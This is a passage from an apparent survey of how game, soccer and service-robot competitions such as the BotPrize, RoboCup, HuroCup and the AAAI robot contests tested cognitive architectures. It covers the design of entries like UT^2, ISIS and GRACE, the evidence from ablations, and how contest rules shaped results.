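The other successful teams started from the contest and asked what gave bots away. Sqlitebot won in 2009. According to Hingston, it kept its long-term memory in an ordinary database, which stored the places where fights had broken out, so that it could return to them, and a table of which spots were visible from which others, so that it could hide when its health was low. When it was making no progress, it ignored some information on purpose so that it would stop repeating a futile action. It also acted partly at random, to be less predictable, and deliberately delayed its reactions.

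ICE was simpler still. The 2009 version had two states, one for collecting items and one for combat. It switched to combat when an opponent appeared, and back to collecting when the opponent died or when it lost sight of the opponent and needed supplies. It used rules to choose the next item to collect, one of seven combat strategies, and a weapon. Like sqlitebot, ICE deliberately played below its ability. It aimed badly on purpose, by an amount that depended on the distance and on how strong the opponent seemed. ICE came second in 2008 and 2009, and first in 2011.

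ISC, which came third in 2008, is harder to classify. It chose its weapons and behaviours with FALCON, a learning system that is one of the adaptive resonance networks, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos count among the cognitive architectures. Its builders could read rules out of the trained network. One rule was roughly that a bot with 40% health that is under fire, has enough ammunition and can see its opponent should stop collecting items and shoot. The builders made other parts by hand, such as the random pause before the bot turned round after being hit.

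UT^2, joint winner in 2012, also combined learning with hand-made parts. Schrum and colleagues arranged its behaviours in a fixed order of priority. Getting unstuck came first, fetching weapons, judging, fighting and chasing came lower, and observing other players came last. The bot ran the first behaviour whose conditions held. This resembles a behaviour tree, a standard technique in commercial games.

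The team used simulated evolution to produce the neural network that controlled the bot's movement in combat. A program made random changes to a population of networks and kept the better ones, judged on damage dealt, damage received and collisions with walls. One network counted as better than another only if it did at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Without constraints, this process could produce a bot with perfect aim, which judges would spot immediately. The team therefore made the bot's shots less accurate when it was moving fast or its target was far away, and blocked some movements, such as backing into a wall.

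The team gave two explanations of why its bot looked human. UT Austin quotes Risto Miikkulainen as saying that a network "evolved to be good also acted much like humans do", so the team did not need to reward similarity to people. But in *UT^2*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen credit the filters on the bot's actions with keeping it human-like even though it evolved for performance. Separating the two explanations would require testing a version without the filters before the same judges.

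The other half of UT^2 was a database of recorded human movement. When the bot got stuck and its scripted responses failed, it looked up a recording that began nearby and followed the same path. It also used recordings to explore. The team left out recordings made while opponents were around, since players were then reacting to them. The method needed recordings of the level being played, and in their 2012 slides, also titled *UT^2*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen still listed new levels as a future goal.

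Schrum and colleagues tested this component with an ablation, removing it and measuring the change in performance. They compared four versions of the bot, which used the recordings for getting unstuck, for exploring, for both or for neither. They used six triggers to detect when a bot was stuck, including repeated collisions and standing still. All three versions with recordings got stuck less often than the version without, and for less time. This is good evidence that the recordings reduced the problem, but only indirect evidence that they made the bot seem more human, because the team counted mistakes and did not ask judges. *Navigation Turing Test* (2021), a paper on judging how human a character's movement looks, describes the team's method as a set of rules for detecting mistakes. The link between getting stuck and seeming less human comes from the 2008 judges, who always took a player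 stuck on a wall to be a bot.

MirrorBot, the other winner in 2012 and the most successful of all the entries, also took its movements from people, but by copying the player in front of it. This distinctive technique was aimed at the judging itself. A judge who jumped or strafed to test the bot saw it do the same, much as a friendly human might. The program did not need to work out what a person would do in that situation, because the judge had just shown it. UT^2's designers, Schrum and colleagues, had considered the idea after losing in 2010, noting that mimicking opponents might help and could even establish a kind of communication.

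### A Soar bot with adjustable reactions

The clearest experiment on what an architecture contributes to human-like play is the older Quake study, in which judges watched taped matches. In *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*, Laird and Duchi changed one setting at a time in a Soar bot that played the shooting game Quake II. All the bot's knowledge of the game was in its 715 rules. It also did more of its own perception than the BotPrize bots. According to Laird's *It Knows What You're Going To Do*, it built its own map as it explored a level and sometimes anticipated its opponent's next move.

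The settings were decision time, aiming skill, range of tactics and aggressiveness. Testing every combination would have required 135 bots, so Laird and Duchi built 11, each differing from a reference version in one respect. The bots and five people played three-minute matches against the same expert. Eight judges then watched videotapes of the matches, recorded from the player's point of view, and rated humanness and skill from 1 to 10. Three judges watched each tape.

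Decision time matters most here because it is the length of Soar's decision cycle, which is a property of the architecture. Research on fast tasks suggests that the equivalent human cycle takes 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. Laird and Duchi predicted that bots running near that speed would look most human.

| Seconds per decision | Kills for each kill by the expert | Judged skill | Judged humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
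| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| About 0.025 (as fast as possible) | 0.93 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

As predicted, faster bots always played better, but humanness peaked at 0.1 seconds and then fell. Every judge who saw the 0.1-second bot called it human, but the most experienced judge, the only one to make no mistakes, did not see that tape. Bots with poor or ordinary aim scored 6.7 for humanness, while one that calculated where its target would be when the shot arrived scored 5.0.

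Laird and Duchi call the work a pilot study, and the table supports their caution. There is no obvious reason for a quarter-second bot to look less human than a half-second one, so the 1.7-point gap between them probably comes from variation among the three judges. All five people scored between 6.8 and 8.3, higher than any bot. But in yes-or-no verdicts on the bots, the judges took them for humans 44% of the time, even though some had been deliberately impaired.

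Even so, the study changed a property of the architecture while keeping the knowledge, the game and the expert opponent fixed, which the BotPrize never did. It did not compare Soar with another controller, so it cannot show that a simple program with the same delay would have looked less human.

### Comparing controllers in the same game

Under the judging-gun rules, BotPrize entries that used cognitive architectures did not generally get higher ratings than the other main entries. The table groups the entries by how they chose their actions, and a dash means there is no figure for that year.

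| Player | How it chose its actions | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious-Robots (CC-Bot2 in 2010) | CERA-CRANIUM | 31.8% | 26.7% | – |
| NeuroBot | Global workspace of simulated neurons | – | 35.7% | 26.1% |
| ICE | Two states and rules (2009 design) | 23.3% | 37.5% | 36.0% |
| UT^2 | Priority list, evolved combat, human recordings | 27.3% | 21.4% | 51.9% |
| MirrorBot | Copying of peaceful opponents | – | – | 52.2% |
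| Native bots | Supplied with the game | 35.4% | 40.0% | – |
| Humans (average) | | 50% | 49% | 40% |

The only large gap in scores is in 2012, between the two bots that borrowed human movements and all the others. Borrowing cannot be the whole explanation, since UT^2 already used human recordings in 2010 and 2011, when it scored 27% and 21%. The UT^2 team attributed its 2010 loss to sniping problems, odd firing glitches, getting stuck and perhaps too much skill, which it called "mostly minutiae". Fixing many such faults and appearing sociable when responding to a judge probably improved a bot's rating more than its general design did. Rule changes between contests may also have helped some bots more than others.

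To test whether an architecture helped, a team would have to compare two controllers, one running on the architecture and one made of plain rules, with the same body, the same information about the game and the same judges. Apparently no BotPrize team did so. CERA-CRANIUM's developers came closest in 2009, when they ran an early version of their bot in ten matches against three bots from a student project at their university, but the scores are average kills rather than judges' ratings.

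| Bot | Average kills |
|---|---|
| Rule-based | 19.2 |
| CERA-CRANIUM | 18.3 |
| Rules combined with learning from rewards | 11.3 |
| Learning from rewards only | 5.2 |

The rule-based bot won narrowly. If these are averages per match, the two leaders made about 192 and 183 kills in total, and a difference of nine could easily be chance. The architecture clearly beat the two bots that learned from rewards, which had only two practice matches to learn from. Its developers wanted an average player rather than a top scorer, because they thought a very strong or very weak one would not pass for human, and they admitted that their bot still made poor decisions in many situations. The scores show that CERA-CRANIUM could play about as well as a set of rules, but not whether it played more like a person.

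Later researchers have added the missing comparison between agents on the same task. *Navigates Like Me* (2023) collected hundreds of online assessments in which people compared how a new agent and several baseline agents navigated a video game with how human players did. The judges could not distinguish the new agent from a person, but they could distinguish the baselines. Because all the agents did the same task, the difference must come from how they were built or trained. However, the judges saw only navigation and did not fight in the game.

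## Robot soccer: what RoboCup tested

RoboCup, which began in 1997, is an annual international tournament in which teams of robots or simulated players play soccer. The team with more goals wins, whereas the BotPrize depended on people's impressions of the players. RoboCup has separate leagues for robots of different sizes and for wheeled and legged robots (Winfield and Studley, 2023, *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*). It later added contests for robots that help at home, at work and in rescues. Its long-term goal is for a team of autonomous humanoid robots to beat the human world champions by 2050.

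### Why the founders chose soccer

The computer scientist Alan Mackworth proposed robot soccer as a grand challenge in 1992. According to *Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (2023), Minoru Asada, Hiroaki Kitano and other Japanese researchers decided in June 1993 to launch a competition named the Robot J-League. So many researchers abroad asked to take part that the founders made it international. The first RoboCup took place in Nagoya in 1997, together with a major AI conference. A rival organisation, FIRA, had started its own robot soccer competition a year earlier.

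In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the former world champion Garry Kasparov. *Variety Wins*, a paper that compares soccer robots with infants learning to walk, presents RoboCup as a reaction to tests like chess. RoboCup's founders suspected that true intelligence might have more to do with adapting the movements of a body than with following rules. Besides planning many moves ahead, a soccer player has to step quickly in any direction while the ball and the other players keep moving.

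The founders also proposed RoboCup as a standard problem for evaluating theories, algorithms and architectures, according to *Simulation leagues* (2014). Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, who are critics of robot contests, make a good case for choosing soccer in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (2011). Soccer happens in real time, requires perception and cooperation, and leaves room for almost every area of AI, from learning to reasoning about uncertainty. People in most cultures also play it for fun, which helps to attract the public. A contest has a fixed date, so the system must work on the day, and everyone can see when it fails, whereas researchers seldom publish such failures.

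Much of the early research used the simulation league, which requires no robots. A program called the soccer server simulates the field, the ball and 22 players, and a separate program controls each player. *Simulation leagues* notes that this league traditionally had the most teams, with 40 in 2013, and that removing problems such as overheating motors lets researchers concentrate on team behaviour. Simulation also makes the results easier for others to repeat.

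### ISIS, a Soar team in the simulation league

The best-documented cognitive architecture in RoboCup is Soar, which made the decisions for ISIS, a simulation team from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Marsella, Adibi and colleagues report in *Experiences acquired in the design of RoboCup teams* that ISIS won five games and lost one in 1997, finishing third of more than 30 teams. A new version came fourth in 1998.

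The server gave players some of the difficulties people face. A player could act every 100 milliseconds, but in 1997 it received new information about its surroundings only every 300 milliseconds. It could see only a cone in front of it, its senses and movements were noisy, and it got tired if it ran too much. Players could communicate only through the server, which limited the range and number of their messages.

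In *Using an Explicit Model of Teamwork in RoboCup*, Tambe, Adibi and colleagues describe a player with two layers. The lower layer, written in C, processed what the player sensed and calculated its options. For a kick, it always offered three directions: a shot at goal that avoided crowds of opponents, a clearance, and a shot at the middle of the goal regardless of where the opponents were. The upper layer, which ran on Soar, chose among the options.

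The programmers wrote the routines for the clearance and the straight shot by hand, but for the shot that avoided opponents they used C4.5, a program that learns rules from examples. Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues explain in *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts* that a human specialist labelled 3,000 shooting situations with the best of three directions. C4.5 learned from 1,600 of them and was tested on the other 1,400. Over 50 repetitions, it agreed with the specialist 70.8% of the time on average, compared with a third for random guessing. The learned rules greatly improved the shooting, but competition revealed that the players sometimes tried needlessly risky shots against weak opponents, because the training examples assumed strong ones.

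Soar organised the decisions as a hierarchy of operators, its term for candidate actions and goals. The top operator was "win the game". Below it, while the ball was in play, groups of players took on attack, midfield, defence or guarding the goal. Each of these led to more specific choices and finally to actions for a single player, such as intercepting the ball. Operators that belonged to a whole group were new, and they raised the question of how players would coordinate without access to each other's internal states.

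ISIS used STEAM, a general model of teamwork, to coordinate its players. In the theory behind STEAM, a team is jointly committed to a goal if all its members want to achieve it and mutually believe that they have not yet done so. A player who discovers that the team has achieved the goal, or that it is impossible or irrelevant, may not drop it privately and must make sure that the others know too. STEAM also weighs the benefits of sending a message against the drawbacks, so a player can stay silent when teammates will probably see the same thing.

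The three players who guarded the goal normally shared the operator "simple defence", which meant taking up good positions and watching for the ball. While turning or running, a player might not see the ball coming. If any of the three saw it nearby, simple defence became irrelevant, and that player had to tell the others. All three then switched to "careful defence", intercepted the ball and kicked it away. When one of them saw that the ball was far enough off, another message returned the group to simple defence. The players sent these messages without a special rule for when goalkeepers should communicate.

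STEAM consisted of 283 Soar rules, which the group had developed for teams of simulated helicopter pilots in military training. About 35% of them worked in soccer, and the group needed no new general rules for teamwork. This result is useful because few architectures carry abilities from one task to another. But people still had to write the soccer operators, and most of STEAM went unused. For instance, some of its rules allow one agent to take over another's role, but the soccer players had no way to recognise that a teammate could not do its job.

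### Removing the teamwork

Third place does not show whether any of this mattered, because ISIS combined Soar, STEAM, learned shots and C code. The team therefore ran an ablation, setting the cost of communication so high that the players never sent a message. This in effect switched off the part of STEAM that ISIS used. The team then replayed matches against two other teams from 1997, Andhill97, which had finished second, and CMUnited97, which had finished fourth. The table gives ISIS's average goal difference per game, as Tambe and colleagues report it.

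| ISIS version and opponent | With messages | Without messages | Gain from messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS97 against Andhill97 | −3.38 | −4.36 | 0.98 |
| ISIS97 against CMUnited97 | +3.27 | +1.73 | 1.54 |
| ISIS98 against Andhill97 | −1.53 | −2.13 | 0.60 |
| ISIS98 against CMUnited97 | +4.04 | +3.91 | 0.13 |

Teamwork gained the 1997 team a goal or more per game, and gaps that large would occur by chance only about 2% or 3% of the time. Neither gain for the 1998 team was statistically significant. Tambe and colleagues suggest that the 1998 players tracked their own position and the ball's precisely, so they had less need to hear about them from teammates. The 1997 players often had a poor idea of where they were, but one who happened to stay at a known place, such as the goal, could tell the rest that the ball was far away.

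This explanation fits the games against CMUnited97 (about 170) better than those against Andhill97 (about 60). If scores varied from game to game as much as they had for ISIS97, and each setting had half of the games, the true gain against CMUnited97 was probably no more than 0.7 goals, well below the previous year's 1.54. Against Andhill97, it could have been anything from a small loss to a gain of 1.5 goals, so the teamwork model may still have been helping.

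The ablation isolates the contribution of STEAM, which is general knowledge written as Soar rules. To isolate the contribution of Soar itself, the team would have had to put another decision-maker on top of the same C code.

The 1997 ISIS team held up better against CMUnited97 than its designers had expected, even though its players' regions of the field overlapped a good deal, which had looked like a weakness. Several players would run for the ball at once, and the tired or badly placed ones fell behind, so the player in the best position usually reached it. In the 1998 team, each player was responsible for its own region so that two players would not chase the same ball, but a tired player still had to cover its region alone.

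Marsella and colleagues suspect that teamwork generally made up for poor individual skills, because ISIS beat teams whose players had skills its own lacked, such as checking for offside. This is weaker evidence than the ablation, because those teams differed from ISIS in many other ways. The 1997 ISIS players were also bad at predicting where the ball would go between updates, which Tambe and colleagues name as a factor in the only match they lost that year.

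A high place in the tournament did not require great skill either. The same group built ISAAC, a program that looks for patterns in match records. It found a weakness in Andhill97, the 1997 runner-up, that human observers had not noticed. The team had scored on 1 of 71 slow shots aimed close to a goalpost, compared with 63 of 169 aimed nearer the middle. Andhill97 could still finish second because the other teams had faults as well.

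### A simulated nervous system on a scooter

Physical robots add the hardware that the simulation league leaves out. The clearest example of a cognitive architecture on a real field, in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's broad sense of the term, is a brain-based device from the Neurosciences Institute in California. Krichmar (2018), in *Neurorobotics*, explains that the simulated nervous system of such a robot copies features of real brains, such as two-way connections between distant regions. Its builders mainly want to test ideas about the brain by seeing whether a network with a given anatomy produces sensible behaviour in a real body.

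Fleischer, Szatmáry and colleagues (2006), in *A Neurally Controlled Robot Competes and Cooperates with Humans in Segway Soccer*, built their robot for a new RoboCup league that was still being developed. Each team paired a person riding a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled scooter, with a robot built from one. They played with a full-sized ball and had to cooperate to score. The robot had a camera, a laser that measured distances, plastic catchers to hold the ball and a mechanism to kick it.

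The builders later patented the control system, which divides the work between a simulated nervous system and conventional code (Fleischer, Szatmary and colleagues, 2010, *Hybrid control device*).

| Job | Simulated nervous system | Conventional code |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Recognises the ball, both goals, the teammate and the opponent | Prepares the camera image, including its colours and edges |
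| Moving | Turns the camera, then the body, towards an object | Steers around obstacles and limits speed |
| Handling the ball | Supplies the ball's position | Catches and kicks |
| Deciding | | Picks the object to follow and the play to carry out |

When the ball rolls into view, conventional code first compares the colours in the camera image with a table that a person has prepared by cutting a picture of the ball out of a photograph. The result sets the activity of simulated neurons tuned to the ball's colour. These neurons excite an area that represents the ball and also responds to its outline. Areas for different objects suppress each other, so the robot does not take the same patch of the image for both the ball and an opponent.

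The conventional code then checks whether the ball area is active enough to count as a sighting. To chase the ball, it temporarily connects the ball area to the neurons that control the camera. Activity through this connection turns the camera towards the ball. As the camera turns, its position drives the neurons that turn the wheels, so the body follows the head, as it does in people. If the laser detects an obstacle, the conventional code overrides the neurons and steers around it.

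All the soccer tactics were hand-written. A "play" was a fixed sequence of behaviours with conditions for moving from one to the next. In one attacking play, the robot chased the ball, passed it, ran downfield and then started again. The human teammate could say one of about a dozen phrases at any moment, and the robot would switch to the play with that name.

The code was divided similarly. Of roughly 20,000 lines, about a quarter simulated the neurons, a sixth handled conventional control, and a third dealt with sensors and motors. The project is a fair test of whether a large simulated nervous system can recognise and follow objects fast enough to be useful on a field. It provides very little evidence about whether such a system can play soccer, because the simulated neurons never had to choose between a pass and a shot.

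The Neurosciences Institute's team played a team from Carnegie Mellon University at the 2005 RoboCup US Open. The Engineer's *Robo pup for the cup* describes the format as two against two. Argall, Gu and colleagues, who built the Carnegie Mellon robot, write in *The First Segway Soccer Experience* (2006) that they believe these were the first games between two teams of humans and robots playing as equals. In practice, the partners on each team were far from equal. Carnegie Mellon's robot made its own decisions and the person reacted to them, whereas the Neurosciences Institute let the person lead.

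The games were demonstrations with only two teams. A goal for the Neurosciences Institute could reflect the rider's judgement, the kicking mechanism, the hand-written plays or the neural vision, and the score couldn't show which. Credit is harder to assign here than in the BotPrize because one of the players was human. If the link between brain-based devices and RoboCup in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey rests on these games, it is weaker than it looks. The games show that the robot could play safely with people, which was a real achievement in 2005, but they don't rank its architecture against any other.

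### How rules can reward the wrong things

Anderson and colleagues argue that the rules of robot soccer have led it away from the general intelligence it was meant to encourage. Organisers want a fair contest, so they try to anticipate everything a team might do. In humanoid soccer, for instance, a camera on a robot's foot makes it much easier to place the foot behind the ball, and large feet keep the robot stable. Once the rules cover all such details, teams look for advantages the rules leave open and build special solutions that work only under those rules. Anderson and colleagues compare the result to the contrived laboratory problems that competitions were supposed to replace.

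Anderson and colleagues' main example is the small-size league, where each team has five small wheeled robots. Fast wheels that can drive in any direction matter a great deal there, as do two devices with no equivalent in human soccer. One kicks the ball at great speed from anywhere on the field, which makes the game look and sound more like pool. The other, a dribble bar, spins the ball against the robot so that the robot can carry it in any direction. The researchers think teams build this hardware because it is easier to make than good AI.

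The Carnegie Mellon team of 2010 had both devices, but its leader, Manuela Veloso, credited its software. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Robots Add Aggressive Soccer Moves* (2010) quotes her as calling the team's physics-based planning "particularly noteworthy", because earlier teams had drawn on ready-made behaviours. The two views are compatible, since planning may decide who wins when every strong team has good wheels and kickers, even though it couldn't make up for lacking them. But league results alone can't show this, because every team builds its own robots and changes hardware and software together.

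Teams also influence the rules, and a team that has invested in a special device has good reason to keep it legal. The public also likes fast games, which makes such devices harder to ban. Anderson and colleagues say that RoboCup kept using Sony's robot dogs long after the company stopped making them, partly because spectators found them cute. Teams' demands for precision can become absurd. At the 1999 event, one of them had to repaint the centre lines at two in the morning because a team had shown that the lines were 2 millimetres too wide and said its vision system could not cope.

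Soccer is also a narrow problem, even with good rules. Field lines and team colours make it much easier for a robot to work out where it is than in an ordinary building. RoboCup's rescue contest, in which robots search a rough course for simulated victims, is less orderly but has had similar problems. When the organisers replaced the flat floor of the easiest area with angled panels, teams could prepare for those exact panels instead of for rough ground in general.

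RoboCup's organisers have removed the walls that kept robots on the field and the markers robots used to locate themselves, and they have changed the size of the fields. Each change breaks solutions that relied on the old conditions. In the Standard Platform League, all teams use the same humanoid robot, the NAO, so a win cannot come from better hardware, but it is still unclear which part of a team's software made the difference.

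### HuroCup and the case for breadth

Anderson and colleagues helped to run HuroCup, which takes a different approach. FIRA started it in 2002 with five teams, and they say it is the oldest contest for intelligent humanoid robots. The organisers first planned a soccer competition, but teams quickly developed good ways of walking and kicking on a flat wooden floor. The remaining difficulties, such as working out where the robot is, were the same for wheeled robots. So the organisers turned to several events that test different abilities of a humanoid body, and by 2009 there were eight. A single robot must enter every event, without human help and with all its sensing and computing on board, and its scores are added up.

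| Event | What the robot had to do |
|---|---|
| Sprint | Walk 3 metres forwards, then backwards |
| Obstacle run | Cross a 3-metre area without touching walls, holes or gates, though it could crawl through the gates |
| Penalty kick | Score with a ball that the organisers had placed at random in front of it |
| Lift and carry | Carry more and more weight over uneven steps |
| Weight lifting | Walk 30 centimetres with a load of CDs held low, then 30 centimetres with it overhead |
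| Basketball | Pick up a table tennis ball and throw it into a basket |
| Marathon | Walk 42.195 metres outdoors as fast as possible on one set of batteries |
| Climbing wall | Climb a wall with holds in random places |

A device that helps in one HuroCup event tends to hurt in others. A special motor for throwing would add weight at the top of the robot and make it harder to balance with a load. Anderson and colleagues report that teams rarely added such devices, and that the robots still had just two legs, two arms and a camera. This is their impression of a competition they organised, and they give no measurements, but their explanation is plausible and the contrast with the small-size league is large.

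The organisers also preferred to change a task rather than forbid a device. In 2004 about half of the teams used infrared distance sensors to detect the walls in the obstacle run. The organisers added holes and gates, which those sensors cannot easily detect. Fewer teams then used the sensors, and few complained when the organisers banned them for 2009. The organisers also left the colours and measurements in the rules vague, so that a robot could not depend on lines of an exact width.

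HuroCup's total is an example of the average over tasks described earlier, in this case eight tasks. Adding tasks makes the result depend less on any one of them. However, every team knew the events in advance and could write separate task knowledge for each, so a high total shows that one body and one set of software could do eight tasks they had been prepared for. Coping with an unannounced event would be stronger evidence of general intelligence, and placing balls and climbing holds at random is only a small step in that direction.

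### From hand-built players to learned skills

RoboCup's humanoid leagues now limit the special equipment that Anderson and colleagues complained about. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) explains that robots in the Kid-size Humanoid League may use only the kinds of sensors that people have, such as cameras and devices that measure balance and force. The rules also require humanlike body proportions. These limits make it harder to rely on solutions that work only because the robot is unlike a person, and they fit the 2050 goal, which requires the robots to play by human rules.

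Good engineering still won matches within those limits. In 2017 a team named NimbRo entered the league for adult-size humanoids for the first time and scored 46 goals in five games while conceding one. It won all the prizes described in *Grown-up NimbRo Robots Winning RoboCup 2017 Humanoid AdultSize Soccer Competitions* (2018), which attributes the success to the robots' mechanical and electronic design and to the team's methods of perception and control. The score also suggests that the field was uneven, since a new team with little time to prepare could win so easily.

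According to the 2023 paper *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?*, humanoid soccer robots were still far below people in speed and dexterity. They dribbled poorly, had trouble locating the ball and other players, and lacked strategic planning. A cognitive architecture could contribute most to strategic planning, but better plans help little if the robot loses the ball or falls over.

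Recent work has concentrated on these physical skills, mainly using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error with rewards for success. According to *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, the simulation league pioneered this method in RoboCup, and the Standard Platform League was an early user on physical robots. The Standard Platform League's list of publications includes a 2024 report from the team B-Human on vision and faster ball handling, a comparison of deep learning systems for detecting the ball, and work on walking without falling over. None of these titles mentions a cognitive architecture. The list also includes *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, which is closer to the older designs because it puts learned behaviour inside a conventional arrangement of separate modules for perception, decisions and movement.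 ISIS did something similar in 1997, using Soar to choose between one learned kick and two hand-written ones.

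## Service tasks at conferences: the AAAI Robot Competition and RoboCup@Home

Unlike soccer robots, which play on a marked field against known opponents, service robots have to work among furniture and people. Researchers have tested service robots in public at AI conferences since 1992. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held the longest-running early series of these competitions.

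The first AAAI robot contest took place in San Jose on 14–16 July 1992. Anderson and colleagues date the contests from 1991, probably because the idea grew out of that year's AAAI conference, where a start-up's robot wandered through a fascinated crowd after a panel on household robots. Thomas Dean, one of the conference's organisers, used the excitement to win support for a competition, and the first rules went out that September. The robots would have to work live, whereas conference audiences had until then mostly seen videos, which often showed one good run out of many bad ones.

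### CARMEL and Flakey

The 1992 contest had three 20-minute stages. In the first, a robot had to roam an arena about 21 metres across without hitting boxes or people. Some judges dashed in front of the robots or lay down in their way. In the second, the robot had to find and visit ten tall poles standing among the boxes. In the third, it had to revisit three poles in an order the judges announced just before the start. The scores from the second and third stages decided the main prize.

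The University of Michigan's robot, CARMEL, won, and Flakey, from the research institute SRI International, came second. Members of both teams then compared the two designs step by step in a joint paper, *CARMEL vs. Flakey* (Congdon, Huber and colleagues, 1993). Such accounts are rare because teams usually describe only their own robot.

| | CARMEL | Flakey |
|---|---|---|
| Finding poles | A camera reads striped tags that the team put on the poles | Sonar picks out likely poles, and a laser and camera confirm them at close range, without tags |
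| Control | A planner calls one module at a time | Many processes run in parallel, in cycles of a tenth of a second |
| Map | One map of the whole arena | Several local maps, each tied to a wall |
| Preparation | About five months, mostly on new code | Less than a month, building on code for moving around offices |
| Stage 1 | Third | Second |
| Stage 2 | Ten poles in under 10 minutes (first) | Eight poles in 20 minutes (third) |
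| Stage 3 | About 3 minutes (first) | About 11 minutes (fourth) |

The poles in the arena were taller than the boxes, so CARMEL could spot them from far away with its camera and only had to look around from six chosen places. Flakey could recognise a pole only at short range. It followed the walls around the arena and then made trips into the middle, which took much longer.

Congdon and colleagues attribute CARMEL's victory to fast obstacle avoidance and fast, accurate vision, "not cognitive smarts". They doubt that its system would extend easily to other places, because it needed tagged objects and an environment that someone could survey accurately, and its simple search would fail if furniture hid the objects. Flakey's slower method made no such assumptions. They conclude from the two robots' success that the better a robot's sensors are, the simpler its planning can be.

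That conclusion is reasonable, but the two robots differed in sensors, control, maps and speed, so comparing them cannot show how much any one of these mattered. The paper is more convincing about particular errors. Flakey missed two poles because its search routine did not account for objects too close to sense. It also counted one pole twice because the pole appeared in two local maps that the program never compared. The teams could identify these planning and mapping faults because both robots had done the same task and the builders had looked closely at what happened.

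David Miller and his young son, Jacob Milstein, built an entry called Scarecrow for this contest only. It had no map and hardly any memory. It found obstacles by running into them, and recognised a pole when its antenna touched a ring of steel wool that the builders had fixed to the pole. By wandering almost at random, it found seven of the ten poles, and in the last stage it was a little quicker than Flakey. The task didn't reward reasoning very much, since a robot this simple could do it passably.

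The judges also had some discretion in scoring. They disagreed about whether to consider the kind of program that ran a robot or to score only what the robot did. They also let robots restart within the 20 minutes, which the original rules did not provide for. CARMEL set its winning time in the last stage after two false starts.

### From poles to parties

Over the next few years the organisers made the settings more like offices, and then gave up the arena altogether.

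| Year | Task |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Get out of an office and cross a space full of boxes |
| 1994 | Make deliveries in an office, and clean it up |
| 1996 | Arrange a meeting; clear a tennis court of balls |
| 1997 | Serve food to guests at the conference reception |
| 1999 | Attend the conference |
| 2005 | Interact freely with people |

The early tasks had definite end points. *The Winning Robots from the 1993 Robot Competition* (Nourbakhsh, Morse and colleagues, 1993) describes a task in which the robot waited in an office until one of three doors opened, found its way out, and finished when it recognised that it was within two metres of the far wall. The furniture was also a test, because sonar hardly detects thin table legs and infrared sensors hardly detect black cabinets. The 1994 events added recognising and handling objects, according to *The 1994 AAAI Robot Competition and Exhibition*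 (Simmons, 1995).

In the 1996 meeting task, a robot had to find out which of two conference rooms was empty and tell two professors when and where to meet. SRI entered several robots, controlled by software agents that communicated over the internet. Its account, *Many Robots Make Short Work*, explains that the team wanted to show off its ability to control multiple robots. Although the task was fixed, teams could still choose what kind of research to demonstrate.

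The food-serving task had no fixed end point. Guests at the reception helped to judge the robots, and the organisers learned that speech recognition and touch screens worked badly at a noisy party. Robots also had trouble moving because people gathered to look at them.

### GRACE goes to a conference

The Robot Challenge was the most ambitious task. *The AAAI 1999 Mobile Robot Competitions And Exhibitions* (Meeden, Schultz and colleagues, 2000) lists it as new in 1999. A robot had to arrive at the conference centre, find the registration desk, register, go to a lecture hall and give a talk about itself. *2003 AAAI Robot Competition and Exhibition* (Maxwell, Smart and colleagues, 2004) describes the challenge as a noncompetitive event. Organisers expected it to take years to accomplish.

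At the 2002 conference in Edmonton, a robot called GRACE attempted the whole task, using software from four universities and research laboratories and a company, Metrica. GRACE started at the front door, took the lift down two floors, and eventually gave its talk. It completed every part, with a good deal of help.

| Part of the task | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the lift | GRACE approached a patch of wall, found no lift door there and searched nearby | Its sensors could not detect glass barriers, so people put green tape on them |
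| Moving through the crowd | It avoided most people | It kept stopping to ask whether it had reached the desk, and the judges had to clear a path |
| Understanding people | The software interpreted sentences correctly once it had the words | The speech recogniser needed many repetitions, and neither gesture system worked |
| Registering | It recognised a queue and joined it | It misjudged where the queue ended and bumped into a judge, then kept repeating one question because a dictionary had not loaded |
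| Reaching the hall | It used a map that it had made in advance | The layout had changed, and it got lost in an exhibitor's stand |
| Giving the talk | It put the talk together on the spot from a store of explanations | The audience could not easily tell this from a recited script |

A large pink poster also marked the registration desk for it. One news report nevertheless said that the robot had needed no human assistance.

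A person out of sight steered CoWorker, a robot from the company iRobot, over the internet using only its sensor data. CoWorker covered the same route efficiently, though somebody had to press the lift buttons for it. Wheels and sensors alone therefore probably don't explain GRACE's difficulties in finding its way, although the comparison is rough because the two robots had different hardware.

The third participant, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not attempt to register or speak, but its robot mapped the building well as it explored. All three participants received awards. GRACE received three, including one for human-computer interaction, although speech had been its weakest point. The awards recognised how much each team had tried and would be poor evidence for ranking the systems. In 2003 GRACE and Lewis, a robot from Washington University in St. Louis, both completed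 the challenge and answered questions after their talks.

GRACE combined software from separate groups. Schermerhorn, Kramer and colleagues, who built a later entry, describe the integration as somewhat ad hoc. A cognitive architecture should integrate its software better, because its parts are meant to fit together from the start.

### DIARC in 2006

Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey pairs the AAAI contest with DIARC ("distributed integrated affect, reflection, cognition"), which a group then at the University of Notre Dame developed for robots that talk with people. According to *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC*, the group first took it to the contest's Open Interaction Event in 2005, with a robot waiter in mind. Another of the group's papers, *First Steps toward Natural Human-Like HRI*, compares that experience with laboratory tests on human subjects.

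The 2006 entry, a robot called Rudy, is the better documented. Schermerhorn, Kramer and colleagues, in *DIARC*, describe how its parts worked together.

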